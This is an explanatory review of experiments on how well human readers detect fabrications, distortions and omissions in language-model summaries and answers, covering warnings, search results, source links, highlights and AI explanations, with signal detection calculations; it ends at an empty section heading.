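# Whether readers catch errors in fluent language-model summaries

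## What counts as an error in a summary, and how catching one is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can summarize a report, a meeting or a medical consultation in a few readable sentences, and many people now read these summaries instead of the originals. Some of the summaries contain errors, and psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to measure how often readers notice them. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers count as an error, what readers can check the summary against, and how detection is scored.

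Suppose a structural engineer sends this memo to a head teacher (the memo and its summary are both invented):

> We inspected the gym roof on 3 March. Two of its eleven beams show rust, which is probably superficial. The gym can stay open for classes. Please hold no assemblies there until we have inspected the north end, which we could not reach.

A language model condenses it as follows:

> Engineers inspected the gym roof on 3 March and found rust on two of its eleven beams, which date from 1987. The rust is superficial, and the gym can stay open for classes.

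The date is a fabrication, which is content in a summary that the source does not support. The second sentence opens with a distortion. Its content comes from the memo, but omitting the engineer's "probably" changes the meaning. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) call this "hardened uncertainty" in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. In their example, a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" becomes a definite diagnosis in the clinical note.

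The ban on assemblies is an omission, meaning content that matters to the reader's purpose but is missing from the summary. The definition has to include the purpose because every summary leaves things out. A head teacher with an assembly on Friday needs to know about the ban, but a pupil wondering whether gym class is on does not. Fox and colleagues apply a stricter test that does not depend on the reader. They check whether the facts established in a consultation appear in the note, though they grant that a concise note can legitimately drop some of them.

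Researchers on summarization usually call the first two kinds of error "hallucination". Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any stretch of words that the source does not support. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the source and extrinsic if it adds material from outside, which corresponds roughly to distortion and fabrication. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, instead call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither support nor contradict it. The lost "probably" is hard to classify under their definitions, because calling the rust superficial does not contradict the engineer's guess. Neither scheme covers omissions, since both classify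 only words that appear in the summary.

A statement in a summary is faithful if the source supports it, even if the source is wrong. The count of two rusty beams is faithful to the engineer's report even if the engineer miscounted and there are three. The 1987 date is a fabrication even if it is correct, because the report doesn't give it. Maynez and colleagues call a correct but unsupported statement a factual hallucination and are willing to accept one where it improves the summary, though they note that the field has no consensus on this. For someone who relies on the summary to learn what the engineer wrote, the date is an error whether or not it is true.

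### What a reader can check against

Readers of a summary have either the summary alone, the summary and its source, or both with an aid for checking.

A reader who has only the summary can find errors using prior knowledge and contradictions within the text. Some of this checking is passive: *Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) describes how readers match each new sentence against earlier sentences and long-term memory. The matching is fairly shallow, and a mismatch can slow readers down without their noticing it. A head teacher who remembers the gym going up in 2004 may well stumble over "1987". But nothing in the summary reveals the lost "probably" or the ban on assemblies. Prior knowledge also tests whether a sentence is true, not whether it is faithful to the source. Readers will therefore tend to pass a fabrication that happens to be true and may mark a faithful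 sentence that surprises them, so their scores measure their sense of what is plausible.

A reader with the source can in principle detect all three errors, but each requires a different search. To catch the distortion, the reader finds one sentence in the memo and compares the wording. To confirm that 1987 is unsupported, the reader has to go through the whole memo and find no date. To catch the omission, the reader has to check whether each point in the memo appears in the summary and, if it doesn't, whether its absence matters. This takes a minute with a four-sentence memo, but with a 200-page report the reader would be doing the work the summary was supposed to save. Readers may also not use a source they are given, so an experiment that prints source and summary side by side measures something different from one that supplies a link. An experimenter who supplies a link needs to record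 who opened it.

Aids to checking include links from each summary sentence to its source passage, highlighting of doubtful phrases, and a second language model that compares the summary with the source and flags problems. Links make distortions considerably faster to find, but they help little with omissions because a missing point has no sentence to link from. Aids also make mistakes, and a reader who sees no flag may assume there is no error.

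### Keeping score

A reader might check 100 summary sentences, 10 of which are wrong, and mark nine as errors, of which four are wrong and five are sound. Four rates describe the reader's performance.

| Rate | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | wrong sentences that the reader marks | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| False alarm rate | sound sentences that the reader marks | 5 of 90, or 5.6% |
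| Precision | marked sentences that really are wrong | 4 of 9, or 44% |
| Accuracy | sentences that the reader judges correctly | 89 of 100, or 89% |

Accuracy means very little here, although it looks respectable. Someone who accepts all 100 sentences without reading them reaches 90%, one point higher, and catches no errors. When errors are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how many sentences were correct to begin with. Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the same reader, with the same catch rate and false alarm rate, checked text with one wrong sentence in a hundred, precision would drop from 44% to about 7%.

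The catch rate alone can overstate how well readers detect errors, since a reader who marks every sentence scores 100%. An experiment that shows participants only faulty text therefore cannot distinguish perceptive readers from distrustful ones. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test that scores only catches "rewards suspicion", and they recommend placing true but surprising statements next to the errors and scoring both.

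Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, separates those two qualities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who oversee AI systems in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Under this theory, every sentence seems wrong to the reader to some degree. Incorrect sentences seem more wrong than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap, so some correct sentences seem odd and some incorrect ones seem fine. The reader sets a threshold and marks every sentence that exceeds it.

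Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas, which in the terms used here read:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1, and 16% becomes about −1. For the reader above, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(5.6%) is −1.59, so d′ is 1.34 and c is 0.92. A d′ of zero would mean that the reader cannot tell wrong sentences from sound ones. A c of zero would mean that the reader has no bias toward or against marking sentences as wrong. The positive value here indicates that the reader wants a good deal of evidence before marking one.

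If this reader's ability to tell errors from sound sentences (d′) stayed the same but the threshold moved to the neutral point, the catch rate would rise to about 75% and the false alarm rate to about 25%. The reader would catch seven or eight of the ten errors but wrongly mark about 23 sound sentences, and accuracy would fall from 89% to 75%. A threshold can also move without changing accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) calls such a shift "hidden bias" when it comes from the design of an AI tool.

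Over-reliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong. Some readers over-rely because they cannot tell good output from bad, and others because they have doubts but need to be too certain before acting on them. Acting on weaker doubts would help the second group, but it would only make the first group reject more output, good and bad alike.

The formulas don't work for a reader who catches none or all of the errors, because z is then infinite. This happens often when a text contains only one or two errors. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction, adding 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, and advise estimating sensitivity over several tasks. A participant who is shown only one error can contribute to a group's catch rate but has no meaningful individual d′.

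Omissions need a separate scoring method because there is no wrong sentence to mark. In their tests of AI checkers, Fox and colleagues score whole notes. They pair each incomplete note with a version that differs only by including the missing fact, and they count a flag on the complete version as a false alarm. Experimenters can score human readers the same way.

### Planted errors, natural errors and vigilance

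All of these rates require an answer key. One way to get one is to plant the errors. The experimenter starts with a text known to be sound and inserts or removes something, and so knows exactly what a reader should find. Peh and colleagues use code to insert errors into an AI's draft after the model has replied, because the model refused when they instructed it to state a falsehood, and its reply sometimes included an explanation that revealed the planted error. Omissions are hard to plant in clinical notes because deleting one statement often leaves the same fact elsewhere in the note. Only 71 of the 126 complete removals that Fox and colleagues attempted passed their checks.

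Planted errors may be cruder or subtler than the ones language models make, and a catch rate for them applies to real errors only as far as the two are alike. Natural errors, which the model made without being asked to, avoid this problem but have two others. Several of their features vary together, so it is hard to say which one made an error easy or hard to see. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* acknowledges this difficulty for natural grammar mistakes. Somebody also has to find the errors first. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators judge every pair of article and summary. Any errors the annotators overlook are left out of the count, and ordinary readers would probably overlook them too, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

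With either kind of error, taking part in an experiment can change how people read, partly because of the instructions. Frick and Schüler discuss a theory in which the passive matching of sentences may be followed by a second, deliberate step, where the reader tries to resolve a mismatch. Whether readers take that step depends partly on their goals, and a participant told to find mistakes has a goal that someone reading to learn the roof's condition lacks. In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, Harris and Perfetti (2016) varied this goal by giving participants the same error-filled biography of Al Gore under three sets of instructions: to read for errors and information, for errors only, or for comprehension only.

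The frequency of errors is another reason. Harris and Perfetti planted 60 errors in 14 pages, about one in every fifth or sixth line, and remark that spreading them over a longer text would presumably have made readers less attentive. Signal detection theory gives an idea of how large this effect could be. The best threshold depends on what the outcomes are worth and on how common errors are, and Peh and colleagues give the rule. A checker should mark a statement when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong statement as from a sound one, where

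β = (share sound ÷ share wrong) × (value of passing a sound statement + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

The reader in the worked example behaves as if β were 3.4. With nine sound sentences to every wrong one, that threshold is best for someone who cares about 2.6 times as much about judging a wrong sentence correctly as about judging a sound one correctly. If the reader's sensitivity and these stakes stay fixed, and the reader knows how common errors are, the best threshold produces the following rates.

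| Share of sentences that are wrong | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 52% |
| 10% | 40% | 6% |
| 1% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Real readers do not set thresholds by formula and seldom know the true error rate, so the table illustrates a tendency and does not predict any reader's score. The same tendency appears in visual search tasks, such as screening baggage or medical images, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a shift in the threshold, not a loss of sensitivity, and find a larger shift when searchers learn after every trial whether they were right. People who read summaries at work rarely get such feedback, so if the shift carries over from images to prose at all, it may be milder for them.

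Participants who are warned about errors and meet one every few lines probably catch a larger share than they would if they read the same text in everyday life. A doctor checking a note about a familiar patient could still do better, because the doctor has knowledge and motives that a paid volunteer lacks.

### What each design can show

Experiments in which participants see only the text can show how well readers catch errors using prior knowledge and the text's internal contradictions. To find out what readers do when they have the source, researchers need to supply it. If they also log who opens it, they can separate participants who never looked from those who looked and missed the error. Omissions need separate experiments, with a list of what the text should have contained or a complete version for comparison. In all of these experiments, few participants read summaries in the strict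 sense; most read an answer, an extracted fact or a draft note.

Fluency (how easily a text reads, apart from whether it is correct), a confident tone, length and time pressure might each change the catch rate. To test one of them, researchers have to vary it alone and assign readers to the versions at random. If long and short summaries also differ in subject or quality, comparing them cannot show whether length affects the catch rate.

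Surveys and workplace records come closest to measuring ordinary reading. They cover casual readers as well as reviewers, who approve, correct or reject AI output. Surveys record what people believe or admit about their own checking. Edit logs show what people changed, but a draft may have been left unedited because it was correct or because nobody read it. Neither source can show what share of errors people catch without an independent count of the errors in those drafts.

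## Experiments in which readers see only the text

In the simplest experiments on error detection, participants read a text and judge its accuracy with nothing to check it against. Mahjabin Nahar of Pennsylvania State University and colleagues ran two such experiments on chatbot answers to general-knowledge questions, and in the second they also gave some participants web search results. Other researchers have used summaries of product reviews and of search results, and measured what readers later believed or bought.

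### Fabricated answers, with and without a warning

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) used 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in September 2023, wrote three answers to each question: a genuine one (which the researchers checked by hand), one with a minor fabrication and one with a major one. The answers had no source document, so a fabrication here is a false statement that the model made up. ChatGPT was trained to avoid writing falsehoods, so the researchers presented the task as a game. They kept a question only if two models both classified neither false answer as implying the genuine one.

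One question is what color the sun is when seen from space. The genuine answer is white. In the minor fabrication, the sun "surprisingly" has a pale violet hue. In the major one, space agencies closely guard the secret of its color, though recent revelations suggest it is neon green.

The participants were 419 U.S. adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. Each read 18 answers in random order, six of each kind, and rated them from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

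| Type of answer | Mean rating, no warning | Mean rating, warning | Catch rate, no warning | Catch rate, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | n/a | n/a |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

Participants rated true answers well above false ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but they seldom rated a minor fabrication as inaccurate. Without a warning, they caught a quarter of the minor fabrications and just under half of the major ones. The average rating of a minor fabrication was slightly on the accurate side of the midpoint, which suggests that many readers had doubts but chose a middling score. Nahar and colleagues describe the catch rates without a warning as at or below chance, although a 50% chance of guessing true or false correctly is a poor benchmark for a five-point scale. Across both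 groups, participants identified 72% of the genuine answers, so the false alarm rate was at most 28%.

Readers probably had an easier task here than they would in ordinary use. Twelve of every 18 answers were false, which should have made people more willing to mark an answer as wrong. The false answers also had a distinctive style, with "surprisingly" in one and talk of secrets and revelations in another. When asked afterwards why they had judged content to be made up, 71% of participants mentioned unverifiable claims, 58% mentioned logical errors, and a similar share mentioned a lack of common sense. Readers can look for all of these without a source. An accidental error, such as a wrong date, shows none of these signs because the model writes it in the same tone as a correct one.

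The warning raised the catch rate by about six percentage points for minor fabrications and nine for major ones. The average rating of true answers did not fall, so the warning seems to have made readers better at telling true answers from fabricated ones (more sensitive, in signal detection terms) and not just more suspicious. Perhaps the warned readers searched their memories more deliberately. Nahar and colleagues point out that this would help only people with the relevant knowledge, and they suspect that Prolific's fairly educated volunteers have more of it than the general public. The improvement was small, and even with a warning beside every answer, readers missed two-thirds of the minor fabrications.

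Before rating each answer, participants could click buttons to like, dislike or share it, which is closer to what a casual reader does. They liked 71% of the genuine answers, 52% of the minor fabrications and 34% of the major ones. The warning led them to dislike fabrications more often, but it did not significantly affect what they liked or shared.

### Adding search results

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, ran a similar experiment with newer models and gave some participants a way to check the answers. The questions again came from TruthfulQA, and GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 answered them in August 2024. Each of the 560 participants rated nine answers, three of each kind, and rated their confidence in each judgment.

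One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. The third group ran the search themselves, starting from a ready-typed query they could edit, and uploaded a screenshot of what they found. The uploads confirm that the third group searched, but it is less certain that the second group read the screenshots they were given.

| | No results | Fixed results | Own search |
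|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rating, genuine | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy rating, minor fabrication | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy rating, major fabrication | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Confidence, genuine | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Confidence, minor fabrication | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Confidence, major fabrication | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

Without search results, readers rated genuine answers only 0.32 points above answers with minor fabrications. The gap grew to 0.62 when readers saw a fixed set of search results and to 0.74 when they searched for themselves. Both kinds of search results lowered ratings of false answers by similar amounts, but only readers who ran their own searches rated genuine answers higher. The two sets of results were about equally relevant and correct, so their quality does not explain this difference. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may distrust a system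 that supplies the evidence for its own answer.

Even with search results, the average rating for answers with minor fabrications stayed above the midpoint of the scale, although about 91% of the results in both groups included a correct answer. Some of this leniency may be fair, because an answer with one invented detail can be right about everything else. Some participants may also have skimmed the results or missed the conflict. The experiment reports average ratings, not catch rates, so it cannot show how many people would have rejected the answer outright.

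Confidence was a poor guide to whether a judgment was right. People without search results rated the minor fabrications as fairly accurate and were fairly confident in those ratings. Searching made people more confident about genuine answers, but for minor fabrications none of the differences between pairs of groups was statistically significant. Participants who said they enjoy analytical thinking were more confident about every kind of answer, but they gave lower accuracy ratings only to the major fabrications, which were easier to spot.

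People who saw only the answers rated fabrications higher in 2025 than in 2024. Ratings rose from 3.29 to 3.66 for minor fabrications and from 2.56 to 3.01 for major ones, while ratings of genuine answers hardly changed. These results are consistent with newer models writing more believable falsehoods, but the researchers also changed the prompts and halved the number of answers per person, so the comparison is only suggestive. Models have improved a great deal since, and their fabrications may well be harder to spot than those from either year.

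A web search can help readers check claims about general knowledge, but it cannot replace a summary's source. For example, someone reading a summary of a private meeting would find nothing on Google about what the participants agreed.

### Summaries that change the tone of a review

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues at the University of California San Diego measured how often language models change the tone of a text when they summarize it, and how such changes affect shoppers. According to the university's statement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or model-written summaries of those reviews. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review.

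A tablet review from the project shows how a summary can change a review's tone without containing a false statement. The reviewer calls the tablet fun and useful for the price, praises its speed and looks, complains about storage, mentions connection problems "from time to time", and decides to return it. GPT-3.5-Turbo's summary keeps a clause of praise and then lists the faults, but it leaves out the speed, the looks and the words "from time to time". The researchers' classifier, another language model, rated the review as neutral and the summary as negative. A reader would need to see the review to notice the change.

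In the purchasing experiment the shift went the other way. Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that they had used only summaries that turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. This makes the result much narrower than the university's claim that customers are "32% more likely to buy" after reading a chatbot's summary. (The 32 is also a difference in percentage points. Relative to 52%, the increase is about 62%.)

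Such summaries were uncommon. The first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* breaks down the results for four models that each summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews. Only about 4% of the summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. For three of the models, shifts toward and away from praise roughly balanced. The fourth, Phi-3-mini, mostly toned praise down, turning 21% of the reviews from positive to neutral. These figures give no reason to expect that summaries in general make people more willing to buy.

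The published paper's main figure, a change of sentiment in 26% of cases, counts shifts in every direction and includes summaries of news interviews. Some of those changes may also be labeling errors. The classifier agreed with customers' star ratings on 92% of a sample of 500 reviews, and its 8% error rate is twice the share of summaries that turned positive.

Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 78 for the difference in purchases. If the two conditions were about equal in size, that implies roughly 660 decisions, or nine or ten per person. The test assumes these decisions are independent, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other, so it may misstate how certain the result is. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for a gap this large. But an experiment with 70 people and deliberately extreme examples cannot establish how big the effect is for an average summary,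 how it varies between readers, or whether a slight change of tone matters. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how the effect grows with the size of the shift.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from tone, because a summary is usually shorter and tidier than a customer's review, and the researchers describe no group that read faithful summaries of the same reviews. Accounts of the task also differ. The university's statement describes people saying whether they would buy a product, while ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes a choice between two manufacturers' products. In a separate measure, the misleading summaries raised the price participants would pay by 4.5%, a much smaller effect.

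None of these measures shows how often participants caught errors, because a purchase doesn't show whether the buyer doubted the summary. The results do suggest that few participants discounted the praise. They had little reason to, since an enthusiastic summary looks the same whether the original review was enthusiastic or lukewarm.

### One-sided summaries on a search page

Many people now see AI summaries at the top of search results, where some of the source material is also visible. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, built mock pages of this kind on four disputed health topics: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Each page listed 12 results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. GPT-4o was instructed to condense the results into about 100 words,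 highlighting only the benefits or only the harms. Each summary drew only on the results on the page but omitted one side of the dispute.

The 2,004 participants were chosen to represent American adults by age, sex and political affiliation. Each viewed a page with or without a summary, then rated the product or practice on a six-point scale (for example, from harmful to beneficial). The average rating was 3.43 without a summary, 3.81 with a summary of benefits and 3.05 with a summary of harms. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest, but people saw only a single page for about a minute and a half. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either.

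Having the opposing results on the same page did not cancel the effect of the summary. Readers may still have noticed that the summary was one-sided, since people can be swayed by a text they know is slanted. Participants trusted the summaries of benefits and of harms about equally, although each left out what the other contained. That would make sense if they judged a summary by how plausible it sounded and did not compare it with the results. But the experiment did not fully test whether readers check summaries, because the results were short snippets and participants could not click on them.

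Summaries of benefits had a larger effect on the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic than on those of people who said they knew it well. Summaries of harms showed no such pattern.

Xu and colleagues also asked participants whether the page had contained an AI summary. About a fifth, 387 people, answered wrongly, either overlooking a summary that was there or recalling one that was not. The label was in small type, and some people may have read the summary without realizing what it was. Those people could not have applied any extra caution they reserve for AI-written text. But attitudes shifted in the same way when the researchers excluded everyone who had answered wrongly, so recognizing the summary did not prevent the effect.

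*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models versus Web Search on Depth of Learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants who learned about a topic from a language model's summary gained shallower knowledge than those who worked through web links, and later gave sparser and less original advice about it. The experiments did not test error detection. But if readers rely on their own knowledge when they cannot check a summary, people who learn a subject mainly from summaries may be less able to spot a mistake in the next one.

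### Fluent translations with the wrong meaning

People who use machine translation have faced a similar problem for longer. Someone who cannot read the original language can judge whether a translation reads well (fluency) but not whether it preserves the original meaning (adequacy). In a pilot survey, *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) tested how each quality affects trust. Participants reacted strongly to translations that read badly and were much less concerned about those that read well but had the wrong meaning. Modern language models rarely write clumsy sentences, so readers of their summaries have largely lost even clumsiness as a crude sign of error, and a confident tone may make the problem worse.

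Each error that readers caught in these experiments sounded implausible. A violet sun conflicts with what most people have seen or read, and a secret kept by every space agency sounds like a conspiracy theory. The questions were about general knowledge, so participants had some chance of knowing the answers. Many real summaries are about things the reader has no other knowledge of, such as what an engineer found in a roof last week or what a patient told a nurse. If the summary dates the roof inspection to 5 March when it took place on 3 March, nothing the reader knows conflicts with the wrong date.

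A warning cannot help readers tell a plausible fabrication from a true statement if it contradicts nothing they know, because they have nothing in memory to compare it with. Their catch rate for such errors can be no higher than their false alarm rate, and their sensitivity (d′) is zero.

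## Experiments in which readers can check the source

When a summary is based on an engineer's memo, a reader who has the memo can check in seconds whether the inspection took place on 3 or 5 March. Experiments that give readers the source measure whether they find the passage that exposes an error, how long they take, and how often they reject a statement the source supports. The results depend heavily on the form in which readers get the source.

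### The article, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 American adults recruited through Prolific to judge facts that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, covering the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect. The answers were extracted facts rather than summaries, but the longer ones condensed several passages, as a summary sentence does.

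The model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible false ones and edited these to match the true ones in format and detail. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. One article was about the capercaillie, a large grouse. Its main finding was that feeding carrion to predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and more than doubled the number of chicks per hen. The false version, which few people could spot from general knowledge, reported a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

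A button beside each answer opened one kind of support. A third of the participants got the full article as a searchable PDF. Another third got the three paragraphs that a standard search formula matched most closely to the wording of the answer. The rest got a language model's explanation of the answer, without the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgment (correct judgments only) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
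| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False alarm rate (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The passages and the explanations saved time, but the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or confidence. Average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 on a five-point scale in each group. People with the explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were correct.

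The last two rows are a calculation from the means that Irons and colleagues report. If a is the share of correct answers that participants accept and c is the catch rate, then

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3c

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − c)

Subtracting acceptance from accuracy removes a and leaves 0.6c − 0.3, so

c = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 40%. This is approximate because 30% is an average and the means are rounded. It is consistent with the researchers' own comparison of the groups on wrong answers alone, where the explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the article group and 1.78 below the passages group.

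People with the explanations therefore missed about six errors in ten, while people with the article missed about one in four. This matters to anyone who uses the checked answers afterwards, because about one in five of the answers accepted by the explanation group was wrong, compared with about one in nine in the article group. The difference was hard to see in overall accuracy because the explanation group also accepted 98% of the correct answers. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and these rates had stayed the same, the explanation group would have been more accurate, by 95% to 90%, while still catching little more than half as many errors.

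The formulas from signal detection theory give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanations. The threshold for rejecting an answer (c) is 0.35, 0.07 and 1.15, respectively. These values suggest that the explanations hardly affected people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones but made them much more reluctant to reject any answer.

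It is also possible that participants just adopted the explanation's verdict. The researchers told them that "a different AI will check the answer", but prompted the model to justify the answer. The model nevertheless explained why some of the wrong answers were incorrect, and the researchers left those explanations in. Someone who followed every explanation would accept nearly all the correct answers and catch an error only when the explanation said the answer was wrong. If participants caught many of the errors this way, they caught well below 40% of the wrong answers that the model defended persuasively. A model told to look for errors might have helped readers more, so the experiment tests one-sided explanations and does not show that every AI explanation has this effect.

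Participants who saw the explanations also had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, averaging 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for those who saw the passages and 4.1 for those who saw the article. They trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other participants trusted the passages or the article. People who accepted more answers also trusted that AI more. Irons and colleagues point out that each could influence the other, since people may accept answers because they trust the system, and then trust it more because so many of its answers seemed right.

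The harm was greatest for the answers most like summaries. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers separated short answers, such as a location, from those that combined several points into a list or summary. The kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy on short answers. On combined answers, the explanation group was 0.57 standard deviations less accurate than the article group and accepted more answers, by 1.46 standard deviations. The passages group also did somewhat worse than the article group on these, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Unlike the explanation group, it accepted fewer answers than the article group. If an answer lists three threats to an animal and the retrieved paragraphs mention only two, a careful reader may reject a correct list.

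Irons and colleagues connect their results to older research on automation, in which machines that gather information generally help people, but those that also recommend a decision tend to make people worse at noticing errors. The passages left the decision to the reader. They also cut the average time by 28%, apparently without lowering the catch rate, but they increased false alarms.

### Links and highlights

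Unlike an explanation, a link from a summary to its source shows readers where to look without giving them a conclusion. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested such links on GPT-4 summaries of patients' medical notes. Participants saw each summary beside its note, and in half of the tasks, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Twenty-one people took part, one of whom did not finish. The median age was 60, and most participants belonged to a patient and family advisory council.

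The errors were natural ones that either contradicted the note or drew inferences that went beyond it. According to one summary, the doctor had requested tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure, but in the note her blood pressure was stable and the doctor requested new values only for cholesterol. Each participant answered four questions about summaries with errors like this. Each question had five options, any number of which could be right, so a random guess had about a 3% chance of being correct.

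Participants answered 12.5% of these questions correctly without links and 70% with them. With links, they also took less time, averaging 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. Each of the 20 participants answered two questions in each condition, so the percentages represent 5 and 28 correct answers out of 40. The significance test treats all 80 answers as independent even though each person gave four, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

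These scores only approximate catch rates, because someone could notice that the summary and the note disagreed and still choose the wrong options. Even so, the low score without links is striking, given that a typical note was only about 300 words long and appeared beside the summary. On similar questions about summaries that experts had verified, people without links answered 75% correctly. They seem to have mostly answered from the summary without comparing it with the note, so they did well only when the summary was correct.

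These results give no evidence that links led people to accept more wrong content. Links also didn't make participants more confident, so those who got seven questions in eight wrong were about as sure of their answers as those who got most of them right. But links can be wrong. Clinical specialists reviewed 159 links and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a faulty link could make an unsupported claim look supported, a risk their experiment did not measure.

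An experiment with a different kind of highlighting suggests that the risk is real. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models write step-by-step answers and highlight each fact taken from the question in the same color in both the question and the answer. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension problems, with at most two minutes per answer. Each student saw highlights on either all ten answers or none. The source was the problem itself, including any passage that came with it. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

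| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong (catch rate) | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

With highlights, students worked faster and accepted more answers, both correct and wrong. They missed 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. If the spreads that Nguyen and colleagues report are standard deviations across students, and the two groups were about equal in size, the increase in missed wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance (about 2.6 standard errors), but the improvement on correct answers could easily be.

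Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, since models are right far more than half the time. By their figures, highlights improve accuracy when more than about 75% of answers are correct. This is a weak defense because if 90% of answers were correct, students with highlights would judge 82% of answers correctly, while accepting every answer would make them right 90% of the time.

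Links and highlights probably had opposite effects because they drew attention to different things. In the medical summaries, the error was a disagreement between two pieces of text, and the link showed readers both. In the students' task, the colors showed that an answer had used the facts in the problem, but the mistake was often in how the model used them.

Citations may give readers similar false reassurance. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) asked 104 employees of a technology company to rate several displays of one answer about Beyoncé's films. The answer appeared next to the Wikipedia paragraph it came from. The researchers had made about half of the answer wrong, for instance by swapping the years of two films. In one display, numbers after each claim pointed to sentences in the paragraph,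 including sentences that contradicted the claim. Another display highlighted the relevant parts of the paragraph.

Average trust in the system rose from 2.6 on a seven-point scale with the plain display to 3.4 with the numbers and 3.2 with the highlighting, although the answer was just as wrong. Participants also found the answer's accuracy harder to judge with either addition, as average ease ratings fell from 4.3 to 3.8, and some complained of feeling overwhelmed or distracted. Do and colleagues collected only ratings and did not measure how many errors people caught or how long they took. Average trust also stayed below the midpoint. The results therefore do not show that anyone accepted the false claims because of the citations. Everyone saw the plain display first, so trust may also have risen with familiarity. As for detection, 17 of the 104 participants rated the half-wrong answer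 above the midpoint for accuracy before any aid appeared, with the contradicting paragraph in full view.

### Tools that point out errors

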